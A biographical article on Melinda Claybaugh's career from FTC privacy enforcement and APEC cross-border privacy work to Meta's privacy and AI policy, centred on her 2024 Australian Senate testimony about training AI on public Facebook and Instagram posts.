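# Melinda Claybaugh: from the Federal Trade Commission to privacy and AI policy at Meta

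## Legal training and twelve years at the Federal Trade Commission

Melinda Claybaugh is a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. She later became a director of privacy policy at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. She has also spoken publicly for Meta on the regulation of artificial intelligence, including before an Australian Senate committee in 2024. She has worked on privacy law first for the government that enforces it and then for a company subject to it.

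The words "privacy policy" in her job title have two meanings. Most people know a privacy policy as the text in which a company tells users what it does with their data. The FTC's *Privacy & Data Security Update* for 2018 uses the term this way when it describes the agency's complaint that customers of the online lender Lending Club had to open the terms of use and then find another link to reach the company's "privacy policy". US financial privacy law calls such a document a "privacy notice", which is clearer. As a job, privacy policy means working on privacy law and regulation with governments and a company's product teams.

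The public profiles consulted do not list Claybaugh's legal education, any bar admission or any job before the FTC. She very probably trained as a lawyer, since she held the title of counsel at the agency by 2015.

### How the FTC polices privacy

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab noted in *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on consumer privacy or data security. Without one, the FTC has handled much of the regulation in these areas. It has been the primary federal privacy agency since the 1970s, according to Freeman and Bowling's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in Q2 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

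The FTC's main legal authority is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct but does not mention privacy. A company's conduct is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to them. In 2018 the FTC settled with PayPal over its payment service Venmo, alleging that Venmo had misrepresented the steps users needed to take to keep their transactions private. Venmo had also advertised "bank-grade security systems" when, according to the agency, it had no written information security program.

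A practice can be unfair under the Act even if no one makes a false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 2018, the FTC used the ban on unfair practices against people who sold fake pay stubs and bank statements, which help identity thieves.

So the FTC can hold a company to its own promises. If a company promises encryption in its privacy notice but does not encrypt, the FTC can bring a case even if no statute requires encryption. Narrower laws add specific duties, for example on children's data, credit reports and financial records.

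A typical case ends in a consent order, a settlement with continuing obligations. FTC staff investigate, usually in private. If they conclude that the company broke the law, they draft a complaint and negotiate terms, and the commissioners vote on whether to accept the agreement provisionally. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and invites public comments. After the comment period, the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. For InfoTrax, a technology company, the FTC received no comments and voted 5-0 to finalize an order that required outside assessments of information security every two years.

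A more recent case went through the same stages. Hackers used a former employee's login credentials to reach personal data that Illuminate Education, a school software company, held on more than 10 million students. The FTC put the proposed order out for 30 days of public comment, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*. The order was due to last ten years instead of the twenty that had long been the agency's policy. The Commission approved a modified order on June 5, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026).

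The order matters more than the settlement announcement might suggest. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company violates an existing order or breaks certain statutes and rules, but not for an ordinary first breach of Section 5. A company that signs a consent order therefore faces, for the first time, a direct financial risk if it repeats the conduct. It also accepts years of outside assessment. Several of the largest technology companies have been through FTC enforcement, including Facebook, which was already under an order when Claybaugh was at the agency.

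### From enforcement to international policy

Claybaugh spent twelve years at the FTC and held two posts there, according to the International Institute of Communications' profile *Melinda Claybaugh*. In the first, she worked on consumer privacy and data security enforcement actions in the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection. That division presumably dates from about 2006. David Vladeck, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the agency's July 2010 testimony to a congressional committee that before 2006 the Division of Financial Practices had handled privacy alongside mortgages and debt collection, while another division handled identity theft.

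Her profile doesn't list the cases she worked on, and "worked on enforcement actions" could mean anything from investigating a company to negotiating its order. By the end of 2018 the FTC had, by its own count, brought only 75 general privacy lawsuits in its history and 65 data security cases since 2002, or about four a year.

She then moved to the Office of International Affairs, where she specialized in international privacy policy. By September 2015 she was Counsel for International Consumer Protection there, according to a webinar notice, Hunton & Williams' *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Webinar on the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules* (2015). She represented the United States in discussions at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), according to the International Institute of Communications. The OECD is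 a group of mostly rich democracies that issues widely used guidelines on privacy, among other subjects. APEC is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific that operates through non-binding commitments.

*Hugh Stevenson*, a profile published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes another American official who did this, the deputy director who led the FTC's international consumer protection and privacy work. Stevenson headed the US delegation to the OECD's consumer policy committee, served as US vice chair of its working party on security and privacy, and took part in negotiations to revise the OECD privacy guidelines. Claybaugh's title suggests she was on Stevenson's team, although neither of their profiles mentions the other.

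Part of the international work involved enforcement. A website can collect data in one country, store it in another and harm people in a third, and a regulator in any one of them may lack the evidence to act. Congress passed the US SAFE WEB Act in 2006 to let the FTC share information with foreign agencies and help them investigate. In 2010 the FTC joined APEC's Cross-border Privacy Enforcement Arrangement, under which authorities help each other with investigations. The FTC's chairman gave much of the credit to a former commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour.

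The FTC's case against VTech, a Hong Kong-based maker of electronic toys, is an example of such cooperation. A hacker had broken into the company's network and accessed personal information about its users, including children. The FTC alleged that VTech had collected children's data without verifiable parental consent and had falsely claimed to encrypt most of the information that users submitted through two of its platforms. The agency used the SAFE WEB Act to work with Canada's privacy commissioner, and the two agencies published their results together in January 2018. VTech agreed to pay a $650,000 civil penalty, adopt a new security program and undergo independent audits every two years for twenty years. No record connects Claybaugh with the case, but her profile describes this kind of cooperation between data protection authorities as part of her job.

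### The Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The best documented of the frameworks she worked on is APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, a voluntary but enforceable code for companies that move personal data between member economies. APEC's members have very different privacy laws, some have had hardly any, and APEC cannot impose a common statute on them. CBPR therefore leaves national laws unchanged, and participating companies agree to meet a shared standard on top of them. It works in four steps.

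1. A government joins the system and puts forward a public authority that can enforce the rules at home. The United States became the first participant on July 25, 2012, with the FTC as the first privacy enforcement authority.
2. A company that wants to take part brings its practices and its privacy notice into line with the program's requirements. These implement APEC's nine data privacy principles, which include notice, choice, security safeguards and accountability. No company has to join.
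3. An outside body, known as an accountability agent, reviews the company's policies and practices and certifies those that meet the requirements. It is also the first to enforce the rules, as the FTC (2011) explained when APEC's leaders endorsed the system.
4. The public authority is the backstop. A company that advertises its certification has made a promise to consumers, and in the United States a false promise is a deceptive practice under Section 5.

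The last step makes a voluntary code enforceable, and it needed no new American privacy law. It also limits the system, because the FTC can hold a company to the rules it has signed up to but cannot use CBPR against a company that stays out and makes no claim to be certified.

It is hard to judge how much difference the CBPR system made in these years. By the end of 2018 the FTC had brought four CBPR cases, compared with 39 under Safe Harbor, an older arrangement for data transfers from Europe, and eight under Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield. The low number could mean that certified companies kept their word, but it could just as easily mean that few companies had joined.

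Membership has grown slowly. Nine of APEC's 21 economies, including Australia and the United States, belong to the system, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *Navigating Data Flows* (2025). In 2022 the members set up the Global CBPR Forum to admit countries from outside the region, and by late 2025 it had four associates, including the United Kingdom.

It is unclear what part Claybaugh played in creating CBPR. According to the International Institute of Communications, she "helped design global frameworks to enhance consumer privacy protections", but her profile does not name the frameworks. APEC's leaders endorsed CBPR in November 2011, nearly four years before she is first recorded in the international office. The FTC credited itself, the Department of Commerce, US corporations and privacy advocacy organizations, working with their counterparts abroad, with formulating the rules,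 and the only official it singled out was Commissioner Edith Ramirez. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Holding Cross-Border Codes of Conduct Forum on Nov. 29* (2012) lists Markus Heyder, another FTC counsel for international consumer protection, as moderator of the CBPR panel at the agency's public forum that month. Claybaugh may have contributed to the original design from another position, or to later additions such as the companion scheme for data processors, which APEC developed in 2015, but there is no evidence for either.

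She is on record explaining the system to the companies it was meant for. She spoke for the FTC at the Hunton & Williams webinar on September 29, 2015, alongside an official from the Department of Commerce, a privacy officer from IBM and the policy director of TRUSTe, a privacy certification company. They covered how CBPR worked and the practical questions facing companies considering certification. The moderator was again Heyder, who had by then left the FTC for the law firm's privacy think tank. Such moves between the agency and the private side of privacy law were evidently not unusual, and Claybaugh later made one herself.

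### The San Francisco meeting of June 2018

The latest firm date for Claybaugh at the FTC is June 2018, when the agency hosted a meeting of the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities, a forum in which the region's privacy regulators meet twice a year. The FTC's announcement of the meeting, held in San Francisco on June 25-26, lists her as the staff contact, at the Office of International Affairs. The announcement gives no year, but the FTC's July 2018 newsletter reports the same meeting on the same dates as the forum's 49th. A staff contact answers questions about the substance of an event, while a separate press officer deals with journalists, so she probably helped organize it.

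Representatives of 18 agencies from 13 countries attended, by the FTC's count. The first day was for members only. On the second, speakers from government and business joined them to discuss the American approach to privacy, research on the data that internet-connected devices collect, the privacy problems of startups and small businesses, and cross-border data flows. Over the two days, the regulators also discussed continuing investigations, data breach notifications and artificial intelligence. The FTC's accounts do not specifically connect Claybaugh with the discussion of AI.

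If her twelve years at the FTC were continuous and included June 2018, they began no earlier than about mid-2006, around the time the agency combined its privacy and identity theft work in one division. Her years in enforcement would then fall somewhere between 2006 and September 2015, and her international work would cover at least September 2015 to the summer of 2018.

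## Joining Facebook and the move from privacy into AI policy

Claybaugh was still working for the FTC in late June 2018. By May 30, 2024, she was at Meta. OpenUK's *AI for Good Global Summit*, a notice for a workshop in Geneva that day, lists her as a speaker and gives her title as Director of Privacy Policy. There is no firm evidence of when she changed employers between those dates.

Her twelve years at the FTC do little to narrow the gap, because their starting date is unknown. If she started in 2006, around the earliest date that fits, she left in 2018; if she started in 2010, she left in 2022. The earlier dates seem somewhat more likely, since by September 2015 she had already worked on enforcement cases and moved to the international office, but that is a guess. She may even have joined the company after Facebook became Meta in late October 2021. Her profile doesn't give the year she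 joined, though some of her colleagues' profiles do.

### The FTC's orders against Facebook

Facebook was under an FTC order when Claybaugh joined, whatever the exact date of her move. The order dates from July 27, 2012. Some accounts, including Next TV's *OTI's Bankston Joins Facebook*, call it a 2011 consent decree because the FTC announced the settlement in 2011 and made it final in 2012.

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The FTC investigated whether Facebook had broken the 2012 order, and in 2019 the government filed a complaint in a federal district court. According to the FTC, the complaint alleged that Facebook had violated the order in three ways:

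- It had misrepresented how far users could control the privacy of their data, and what they had to do to use those controls.
- It had misrepresented what information it made accessible to third parties.
- It had not set up and kept running a privacy program that could reasonably deal with the risks.

The government also accused Facebook of a new deception under Section 5. It alleged that the company had misrepresented how it would use the telephone numbers users provided to turn on a security feature.

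The deception over telephone numbers was a first breach of Section 5, so it would not have exposed Facebook to a fine by itself. But the alleged violations of the 2012 order did expose it to one, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The FTC announced the settlement in 2019, but it took effect the next year. Judge Timothy J. Kelly entered the court's order on April 23, 2020, and the Commission modified its own 2012 order on April 27, according to the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*. That document is from a later proceeding in which the FTC proposed to modify the order again.

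Claybaugh may have joined Facebook before the settlement, while it was pending, or after the modified order took effect in late April 2020. Nothing on record connects her hiring with the case, and there is no sign that she worked on it at the FTC, where she was in the international office when the investigation began.

### Hiring from outside

Facebook was recruiting other privacy specialists during the investigation. Fortune (2019) reported in January that Facebook had hired Nate Cardozo, Robyn Greene and Nathan White from digital rights advocacy groups. In April, Kevin Bankston announced that he would join too. Bankston ran the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, and had criticized Facebook's privacy practices.

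A Washington Post article republished by NDTV described Facebook's hiring of its most prominent privacy critics as a playbook. The article quoted Alex Howard, an advocate of government transparency, who thought Facebook was working with "a significant trust deficit". Howard's point makes the hires hard to interpret. A company might employ its longtime critics to fix its privacy problems, or only to improve its publicity and have fewer critics outside. Determining Facebook's motive would take evidence of what the new staff were able to change, which job announcements don't provide.

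Claybaugh was not one of these four, who had campaigned for better privacy protection. She had enforced privacy law for the government. When a regulator moves to industry, people usually worry that the company gains someone who knows how the agency builds its cases. Howard's remark was about Facebook's reputation, not about her.

Kevin Martin, another former official at Facebook, had led the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, before he joined the company in 2015. In April 2018 Facebook made him interim head of US public policy, and Engadget (2018) connected the choice with the prospect of stronger government oversight.

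Bankston's new title was director of privacy policy, which Claybaugh later held too. The International Institute of Communications calls her "a Director of Privacy Policy", which suggests that several people could hold the title at once. There is no evidence that she took over Bankston's job.

### What the job involves

According to the institute's profile, her team advocates on specific legislative proposals, which means putting Meta's case to the people who write privacy bills. The team also helps design policy for "complicated or novel issues", where existing law may give no clear answer. The profile does not name any bill or issue.

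Both kinds of work serve what the profile calls Meta's vision of "globally-consistent privacy laws that protect people's data while enabling innovation". The goal was the company's rather than her own. Shane Cahill, a former Irish diplomat who became Meta's director of legislation, leads a team working toward "globally-consistent laws and regulation", according to *Shane Cahill*, his speaker page for CES, the Las Vegas technology trade show.

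Steve Satterfield, another Facebook privacy executive, had explained the reasoning in September 2021. He said the company was open to regulation but that it was hard to build global services around individual laws, according to IAPP's *Privacy director says Facebook is investing in protecting user data* (2021). A feature that is lawful in one country may need a different design or form of consent in another.

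The same argument applies inside the United States, where there is no federal privacy law and states have passed their own. In January 2024, Simone Hall Wood, who led Meta's privacy work on US legislation, spoke at CES in a session with the phrase "patchwork of confusion" in its title, according to CES's *Simone Hall Wood*.

Consistent laws can be strict or lax, though. A privacy campaigner could want a single worldwide law modeled on the toughest now in force, while Meta could want a milder one. The phrase "while enabling innovation" suggests that Meta would resist rules it thought would hold back new products.

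At Meta, Claybaugh's team wanted different countries' laws to become more alike. Her earlier work at the FTC on the Cross-Border Privacy Rules had also aimed at a common standard, but without changing any country's law. Both jobs involve comparing legal systems and negotiating with governments, but she now represents a company with a financial interest in the result rather than the United States.

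### Where she fits in the company

Her profile does not name her manager, but her title and duties suggest that she almost certainly belongs to Meta's global privacy and data public policy team. Erin Egan leads that team as Chief Privacy Officer, Policy, according to Meta's *Erin Egan*. Egan was previously a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. She also ran Facebook's US public policy until Martin took over in 2018.

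Meta describes Egan as helping to shape legislation on "data use issues, including AI, youth, and data localization". Data localization laws require companies to keep data in the country where they collected it. So at Meta, the privacy team handles at least some of the work on AI legislation. That makes some sense, because developers train AI models on large amounts of data, some of it about identifiable people, and privacy law already covers much of that. This arrangement also explains how a director of privacy policy could come to speak for the company on AI without changing jobs.

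Several other people in the policy organization ranked above or alongside her. Satterfield was vice president of privacy and public policy by September 2021 and worked on the company's views on data regulation worldwide, according to his 2021 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Steve Satterfield*. Rob Sherman, who joined in 2012, is vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy. His work has included policy on artificial intelligence and on virtual and augmented reality, according to Metaverse Safety Week's *Rob Sherman*.

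A separate organization, which Meta calls product risk and compliance, handles privacy inside Meta's products. Michel Protti leads its dozens of technical and non-technical teams as Chief Privacy and Compliance Officer, Product. Meta says that thousands of people across the company work on privacy in some way. Claybaugh's profile places her on the policy side, so she would normally explain the company's position on a law. The profile does not say that she is responsible for running the privacy program that the FTC's order requires.

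### Her titles from 2018 to 2025

Sources from different dates give Claybaugh nearly the same title at Meta, but the subjects she spoke about changed. In 2024 she joined a panel on whether companies should release their large language models openly or keep them proprietary. *AI Governance Day*, a report by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, lists her as Director of Privacy Policy.

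In July of that year, Claybaugh returned to a more familiar subject when the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), a business association, helped launch a report on privacy and the metaverse, meaning virtual worlds that people can enter through headsets. The report used the OECD's privacy guidelines as part of its framework, and Claybaugh had once represented the United States at the OECD. USCIB gave her title as "Privacy Policy Director".

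She had the same title in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, according to Digital Watch's *Main Session 2*. *UN Internet Governance Forum Tackles AI Regulation*, from the online safety group ConnectSafely, also gives her that title.

| Date | Title | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Staff contact, Office of International Affairs, FTC | Meeting of Asia Pacific privacy authorities | FTC |
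| May 30, 2024 | Director of Privacy Policy, Meta | Workshop on openness in AI, Geneva | OpenUK |
| 2024 | Director of Privacy Policy, Meta | Panel on open and proprietary language models | ITU |
| July 18, 2024 | Privacy Policy Director, Meta | Launch of a report on privacy and the metaverse | USCIB |
| September 2024 | Global privacy director, Meta | Australian Senate hearing | Press reports |
| June 2025 | Director of privacy policy, Meta | IGF session on AI governance | Digital Watch |

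Press reports of Claybaugh's Senate evidence gave her title as "global privacy director", which is probably a journalist's shorthand. Such variations are common. In September 2021, for example, IAPP called Satterfield a director less than two weeks before Satterfield testified as a vice president. The press version of Claybaugh's title could mislead because it sounds like the company's top privacy job, which on the policy side is Egan's.

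"Director of privacy and AI policy" fairly describes Claybaugh's work by 2024, but no dated source gives it as her title, and I found no good evidence that Meta ever used it as such. Her position in 2026 is unclear because the latest firm evidence of her at Meta is from the IGF meeting in June 2025.

### How AI work grew out of privacy work

Some of her colleagues' titles changed more than hers did. Ayaz Minhas, a lawyer and former magistrate in Virginia, was "Privacy Policy Manager, Artificial Intelligence" at Meta, according to SID-US's *Ayaz Minhas*. By June 2026 Minhas was "AI Policy Manager", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Ayaz Minhas*, a profile in the program for a conference on responsible AI. The SID-US profile is undated, but it credits Minhas with over nine years in privacy and data ethics, and the later one mentions over ten years in technology, so the two may be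 only a year or so apart.

Even under the older title, much of Minhas's work had little to do with personal data. Minhas advised product teams on severe harms, risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. By 2026 Minhas was leading Meta's policy work on assessing whether AI could contribute to biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. Training in privacy law helps with some of this, because privacy teams also assess a product's risks before release. But privacy law was never meant to deal with a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so it is understandable that the later title no longer included "privacy".

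Laura Sherren made a similar move. After a decade in financial services and technology, Sherren joined Meta in 2020 to work on new problems in privacy governance. According to IAPP's *Laura Sherren*, Sherren now leads a team whose projects include the Llama Impact Program, named after Meta's family of AI models, and a set of AI accelerators.

Meta seems to have added AI to the work of its privacy specialists while also creating jobs devoted to AI policy. Hall Wood was still working on US privacy legislation in January 2024, and Claybaugh's metaverse panel that July was also about privacy. These are only two careers, and they don't show that Meta moved its whole privacy staff into AI.

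Claybaugh did not have the most senior of those jobs, at least by title. Erica Finkle, who joined Facebook in 2017, was Director of AI Policy, according to ITIF's *Erica Finkle*, a profile from a Washington technology think tank. TRAI's *Erica Finkle*, a speaker page for what appears to be a 2024 event in Turkey, lists her in the same role. If that date is right, Meta had a director of AI policy the same year Claybaugh gave evidence on AI to the Australian Senate as its director of privacy policy. Finkle had also worked on privacy and developed company commitments on both subjects, so the two jobs probably overlapped.

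By 2026 Paula Farani was also using the title. She leads "global AI policy development and governance efforts" at Meta, according to USHCC's *Paula Farani*, and was previously a commissioner at Brazil's competition authority. It is unclear whether Farani succeeded Finkle or worked alongside her.

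## The Australian Senate hearing of September 2024

Claybaugh gave evidence to the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on September 11, 2024, alongside Simon Milner, Meta's vice president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific region. The Senate had set up the committee that March to study what the spread of AI would mean for Australia. The hearing, in Canberra, was the last of the committee's six public hearings, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*.

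Claybaugh had already briefed Australia's trade press in May 2023 on Meta's response to a government review of the Privacy Act, the country's main privacy law, as Buaya (2023) reported in *Meta releases its submission and response to the Privacy Act Review Report*. The briefing is the earliest dated record of her at Meta, a year before the Geneva workshop, so she left the FTC sometime between late June 2018 and May 2023.

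Brookes reports in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* that, besides privacy, the senators asked what Meta was doing about deepfakes in elections and why it had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track misinformation. Milner answered those questions or promised written replies. Claybaugh's evidence was mostly about what Meta had done with Australians' posts.

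### "We have not done that"

In her opening remarks, Claybaugh said AI had been fundamental to Meta's products since Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006, as Muscat (2024) reported in *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data*. The company was now building generative AI, which produces text and images. Its main generative products were the Llama models, which other developers could download, and the Meta AI assistant.

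Such models learn patterns from very large collections of text and pictures. A captioned holiday photo, for example, helps a model learn how words relate to images. Facebook and Instagram hold a great many captioned photos.

Senator Tony Sheldon, the committee's Labor chair, asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to feed its AI products. Claybaugh replied, "We have not done that," according to Evans (2024) in the Australian Broadcasting Corporation report *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*.

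Senator David Shoebridge of the Greens, the deputy chair, quickly challenged her answer. He said Meta had decided to scrape all the photos and text from every public Facebook or Instagram post since 2007, unless users had consciously made the posts private, and asked her to confirm this. "Correct," Claybaugh said.

She tried to continue, but Sheldon interrupted to complain about the length of Meta's privacy statement, according to The Canberra Times' *Meta Utilizes Public Facebook and Instagram Posts to Train AI* (2024).

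Her two answers seem to contradict each other. She may have first denied that Meta used the old posts and then conceded under pressure, which is how Lazzaro (2024) read the exchange in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*. Or she may have been rejecting Sheldon's wording, because Meta had used public posts and not everything Australians had shared since 2007.

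Some evidence supports the second reading. Evans wrote that the senators were pressing her on whether Meta was taking the data of *all* Australians. News.com.au's *Meta's Admission of Systematic Data Scraping Since 2007* (2024) also described an initial denial, but followed it with a clarification that the company collected posts that users had set to public. A flat denial would also have contradicted Meta's own statement in 2023 that it was training its generative models on publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and text, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

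So Claybaugh was probably objecting to the wording of Sheldon's question. The exact wording matters here, though, and Evans paraphrased it. If the paraphrase is close, Claybaugh's first answer was wrong whatever she meant, because Meta had used posts from 2007. Anyone who heard only that answer would have been misled about what the company was doing.

### What Meta used

Claybaugh then assured the committee that Meta did not train its models on data from the accounts of under-18s, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*. When Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would use them.

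Senator Lisa Darmanin asked about people who had opened accounts as children and since turned 18. Claybaugh took the question on notice, meaning she would answer later in writing. Meta's written answers did not settle the question, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia committee's final report.

| Material | Did Meta use it to train AI? | Source |
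|---|---|---|
| Public posts and photos from adults' accounts, back to 2007 | Yes | Parliament of Australia |
| Posts that users had hidden from public view | No, according to Claybaugh | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Posts from the accounts of under-18s | No, according to Claybaugh | Evans |
| Photos of children that adults had posted publicly | Yes | Evans |
| Posts that people made as children, once they had turned 18 | Meta did not answer | Parliament of Australia |
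| Private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp | Meta did not answer | Parliament of Australia |

The committee also complained that the written answers Meta gave after the hearing did not address photos of children on adults' accounts, a question Claybaugh had already answered in person.

Australians could keep a post out of future training by making it private. According to Lazzaro, Claybaugh told the committee that this did not undo any use Meta had already made of the post. Making a post private also hides it from the public, which defeats the purpose for a small business or an artist who posts to find customers. An opt-out would have let people keep their posts public and still refuse AI training.

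### Why Europeans had an opt-out

Sheldon asked why Australians could not have the option that Meta offered in the European Union. Claybaugh said the European option was a response to "a very specific legal framework", meaning the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is the person's consent. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which can justify a use without consent unless the person's own interests and rights override them. People have a right to object to a use that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Meta relied on legitimate interests for AI training, so it had to give Europeans a way to object.

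It did this through a "right to object" form, according to RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*, a set of comments from academics at the Melbourne university. One of them, the information scientist Lisa Given, noted that Australia had no similar law requiring Meta to offer an opt-out.

Even in Europe, it was uncertain whether legitimate interests could cover AI training. In June 2024, the Irish and British privacy regulators asked Meta for more time, and the company put its plans on hold. Claybaugh told the senators that Meta had paused the launch of its AI products in Europe "while there is a lack of certainty". At the time of the hearing, Meta was already using Australians' posts to train AI, and Australians had no right to refuse. Europeans did have that right, although Meta had not yet begun using their posts this way.

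Shoebridge asked whether the difference was due to the higher privacy standards European lawmakers had set in the GDPR. "That's correct," Claybaugh said, Buckley reported in *Meta execs face call for EU-style AI opt out for Australians*. Information Age reported that she also said Meta would comply if Australia adopted the same controls.

Her explanation shows why Meta had to offer the form in Europe, where the GDPR applies, but not why the company chose not to offer one in Australia, where no law prevented it from doing so. Although Meta argued for globally consistent privacy laws, it was willing to apply different rules in the two places and give less protection to the users with weaker legal rights.

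The hearing also did not establish that Australian law allowed what Meta had done. A law can restrict how companies use personal data without giving people a right to object. Sheldon said in a statement afterward, "If our privacy laws allow this, they need to be changed." Australia's privacy regulator had asked Meta for a meeting about its AI products in June, according to Information Age.

### The argument over consent

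The senators objected mainly that users had never agreed to have their posts used to train AI. Sheldon said Meta "must think we're mugs" to claim that someone who uploaded a family photo in 2007 had consented to its use in training a technology that did not yet exist. Shoebridge gave the example of a mother who announced her daughter's birth on Facebook in 2010 and posted about the girl's fifth birthday in 2015. He said she could not have expected Meta to feed her daughter's name and face into an AI model, and asked Claybaugh whether she couldn't see the ethical problem.

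Claybaugh called that "a subjective determination". She said Meta filtered personal information out of its training data and had a "layered approach" to stop its products from reproducing someone's personal data or linking it to a particular person.

These measures address a real risk, because models sometimes memorize and repeat parts of their training data. They don't resolve Shoebridge's question of whether Meta should have used the photos without permission. Asked whether a user in 2007 could have knowingly consented, Claybaugh said, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." Meta did not answer a written follow-up question on the same point, according to the Parliament of Australia.

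Meta cited its privacy policy and terms of service as its justification. News.com.au put the two together at about 25,000 words, while other reports put the privacy policy alone at 20,000. "I would guess most people are not reading the terms of service," Claybaugh said. Her candid answer weakened the company's case, since a user who has not read the terms can hardly have agreed to a particular use described in them. The committee's report cited research suggesting that an average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they came across.

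Claybaugh mainly argued that using the posts made the models better. She said Meta was not simply "hoarding data", because a flexible and powerful model needs a great deal of data, which must be representative for the model to avoid bias. Milner made a similar case for local material. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they've been stealing Aussie content to 'train AI tools'* (2024) reports that one of the two told the committee it was "incredibly helpful to have a lot of data from Australians".

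This argument has some merit, since a model trained mostly on American posts will probably know less about Australian slang, places and politics. But that is a reason to use plenty of Australian data, not everyone's. An opt-out would damage the models only if a great many people used it, or if those who did were very different from those who didn't. Neither witness appears to have offered evidence that either would happen, and Meta had already accepted the risk in Europe.

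Senator Varun Ghosh suggested going further, so that Meta would use people's data only if they opted in. Milner replied that most people online would find it "extremely annoying" if they always had to opt in. That is a fair objection to constant pop-ups but a less convincing one to a single question about AI training. It does not apply to an opt-out, because people are not interrupted by one.

Dana McKay, also at RMIT, offered more measured criticism from outside the hearing. McKay noted that search engines had long copied public web pages and could not have existed otherwise. Website owners accepted this because search brought them visitors. McKay was not sure that Australians had got anything comparable from Meta. McKay also thought that Meta might have broken European law if the Australian posts included photos of Europeans.

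### After the hearing

Meta sent the committee further written answers on September 18 and October 24, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*. In November, the committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), criticized Amazon, Google and Meta for giving opaque answers and avoiding questions about their training data.

The committee made three recommendations that bear directly on companies like Meta:

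- Australia should pass a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI that covers the whole economy.
- The law should explicitly list general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. Their developers would then face stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability.
- Developers should have to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and to license and pay for them.

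The committee said its direct dealings with the developers had increased its concerns about these models, so the evidence from Meta, Amazon and Google seems to have hardened its position. The committee also sought changes to privacy law, according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*. Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they agreed that AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges but wanted safeguards that would not hinder its opportunities.

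The government had promised to overhaul the Privacy Act before the hearing, and it introduced its bill on September 12, the day after Claybaugh testified. Parliament passed the bill at the end of November. The new law let people sue over serious invasions of privacy and provided for a children's online privacy code. It did not close the gap Claybaugh had described, because it gave Australians no general right to object to a company's use of their data.

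The proposed AI law has also made little progress. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws. It tabled its formal response to the committee on April 1, 2026, about sixteen months after the final report (Australian Government, 2026). The response's overview compares AI to electricity and the internet as a technology that can reshape productivity, business and public services.

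Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the EU. It began in late May, after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop it. Europeans could still object by filling in a form. It is unclear whether Meta had offered Australians a similar form by 2026.

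## Speaking for Meta on AI governance, 2024 to 2025

In Canberra, the senators mostly wanted to know what Meta had done with people's data. At three international meetings on AI governance, Claybaugh could say more about what Meta wanted from governments. AI governance means the laws, technical standards and company commitments that steer how people build and use AI. The first meeting was in Geneva in May 2024, before the Senate hearing, and the other two, in Riyadh and in Lillestrøm, Norway, came after it. None of the meetings could make binding rules. Claybaugh spoke for Meta each time, so her remarks are better evidence of the company's position than of her private opinions.

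### Geneva: how open a model should be

On May 29, 2024, Claybaugh joined a panel at AI Governance Day on whether companies should share their large language models. The other speakers came from the Linux Foundation, Google, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

A company can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it from there, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, most recently Llama 3, but not their training data.

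Claybaugh said the choice between open and closed models was "not a binary", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *To share or not to share* (2024). Meta weighed the risks and its business reasons each time, and she would not promise that it would release everything in future. It might, for example, give a model to researchers first and to everyone else after "some pressure testing". That order makes sense because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

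She also said that an open model could still have safeguards. Meta filtered the training data and assessed risks during development. On release, it gave developers a guide to responsible use and safety tools they could build into their products, and asked them to report bugs and risks. The measures after release depend on the developers, who can ignore the guide and leave out the tools.

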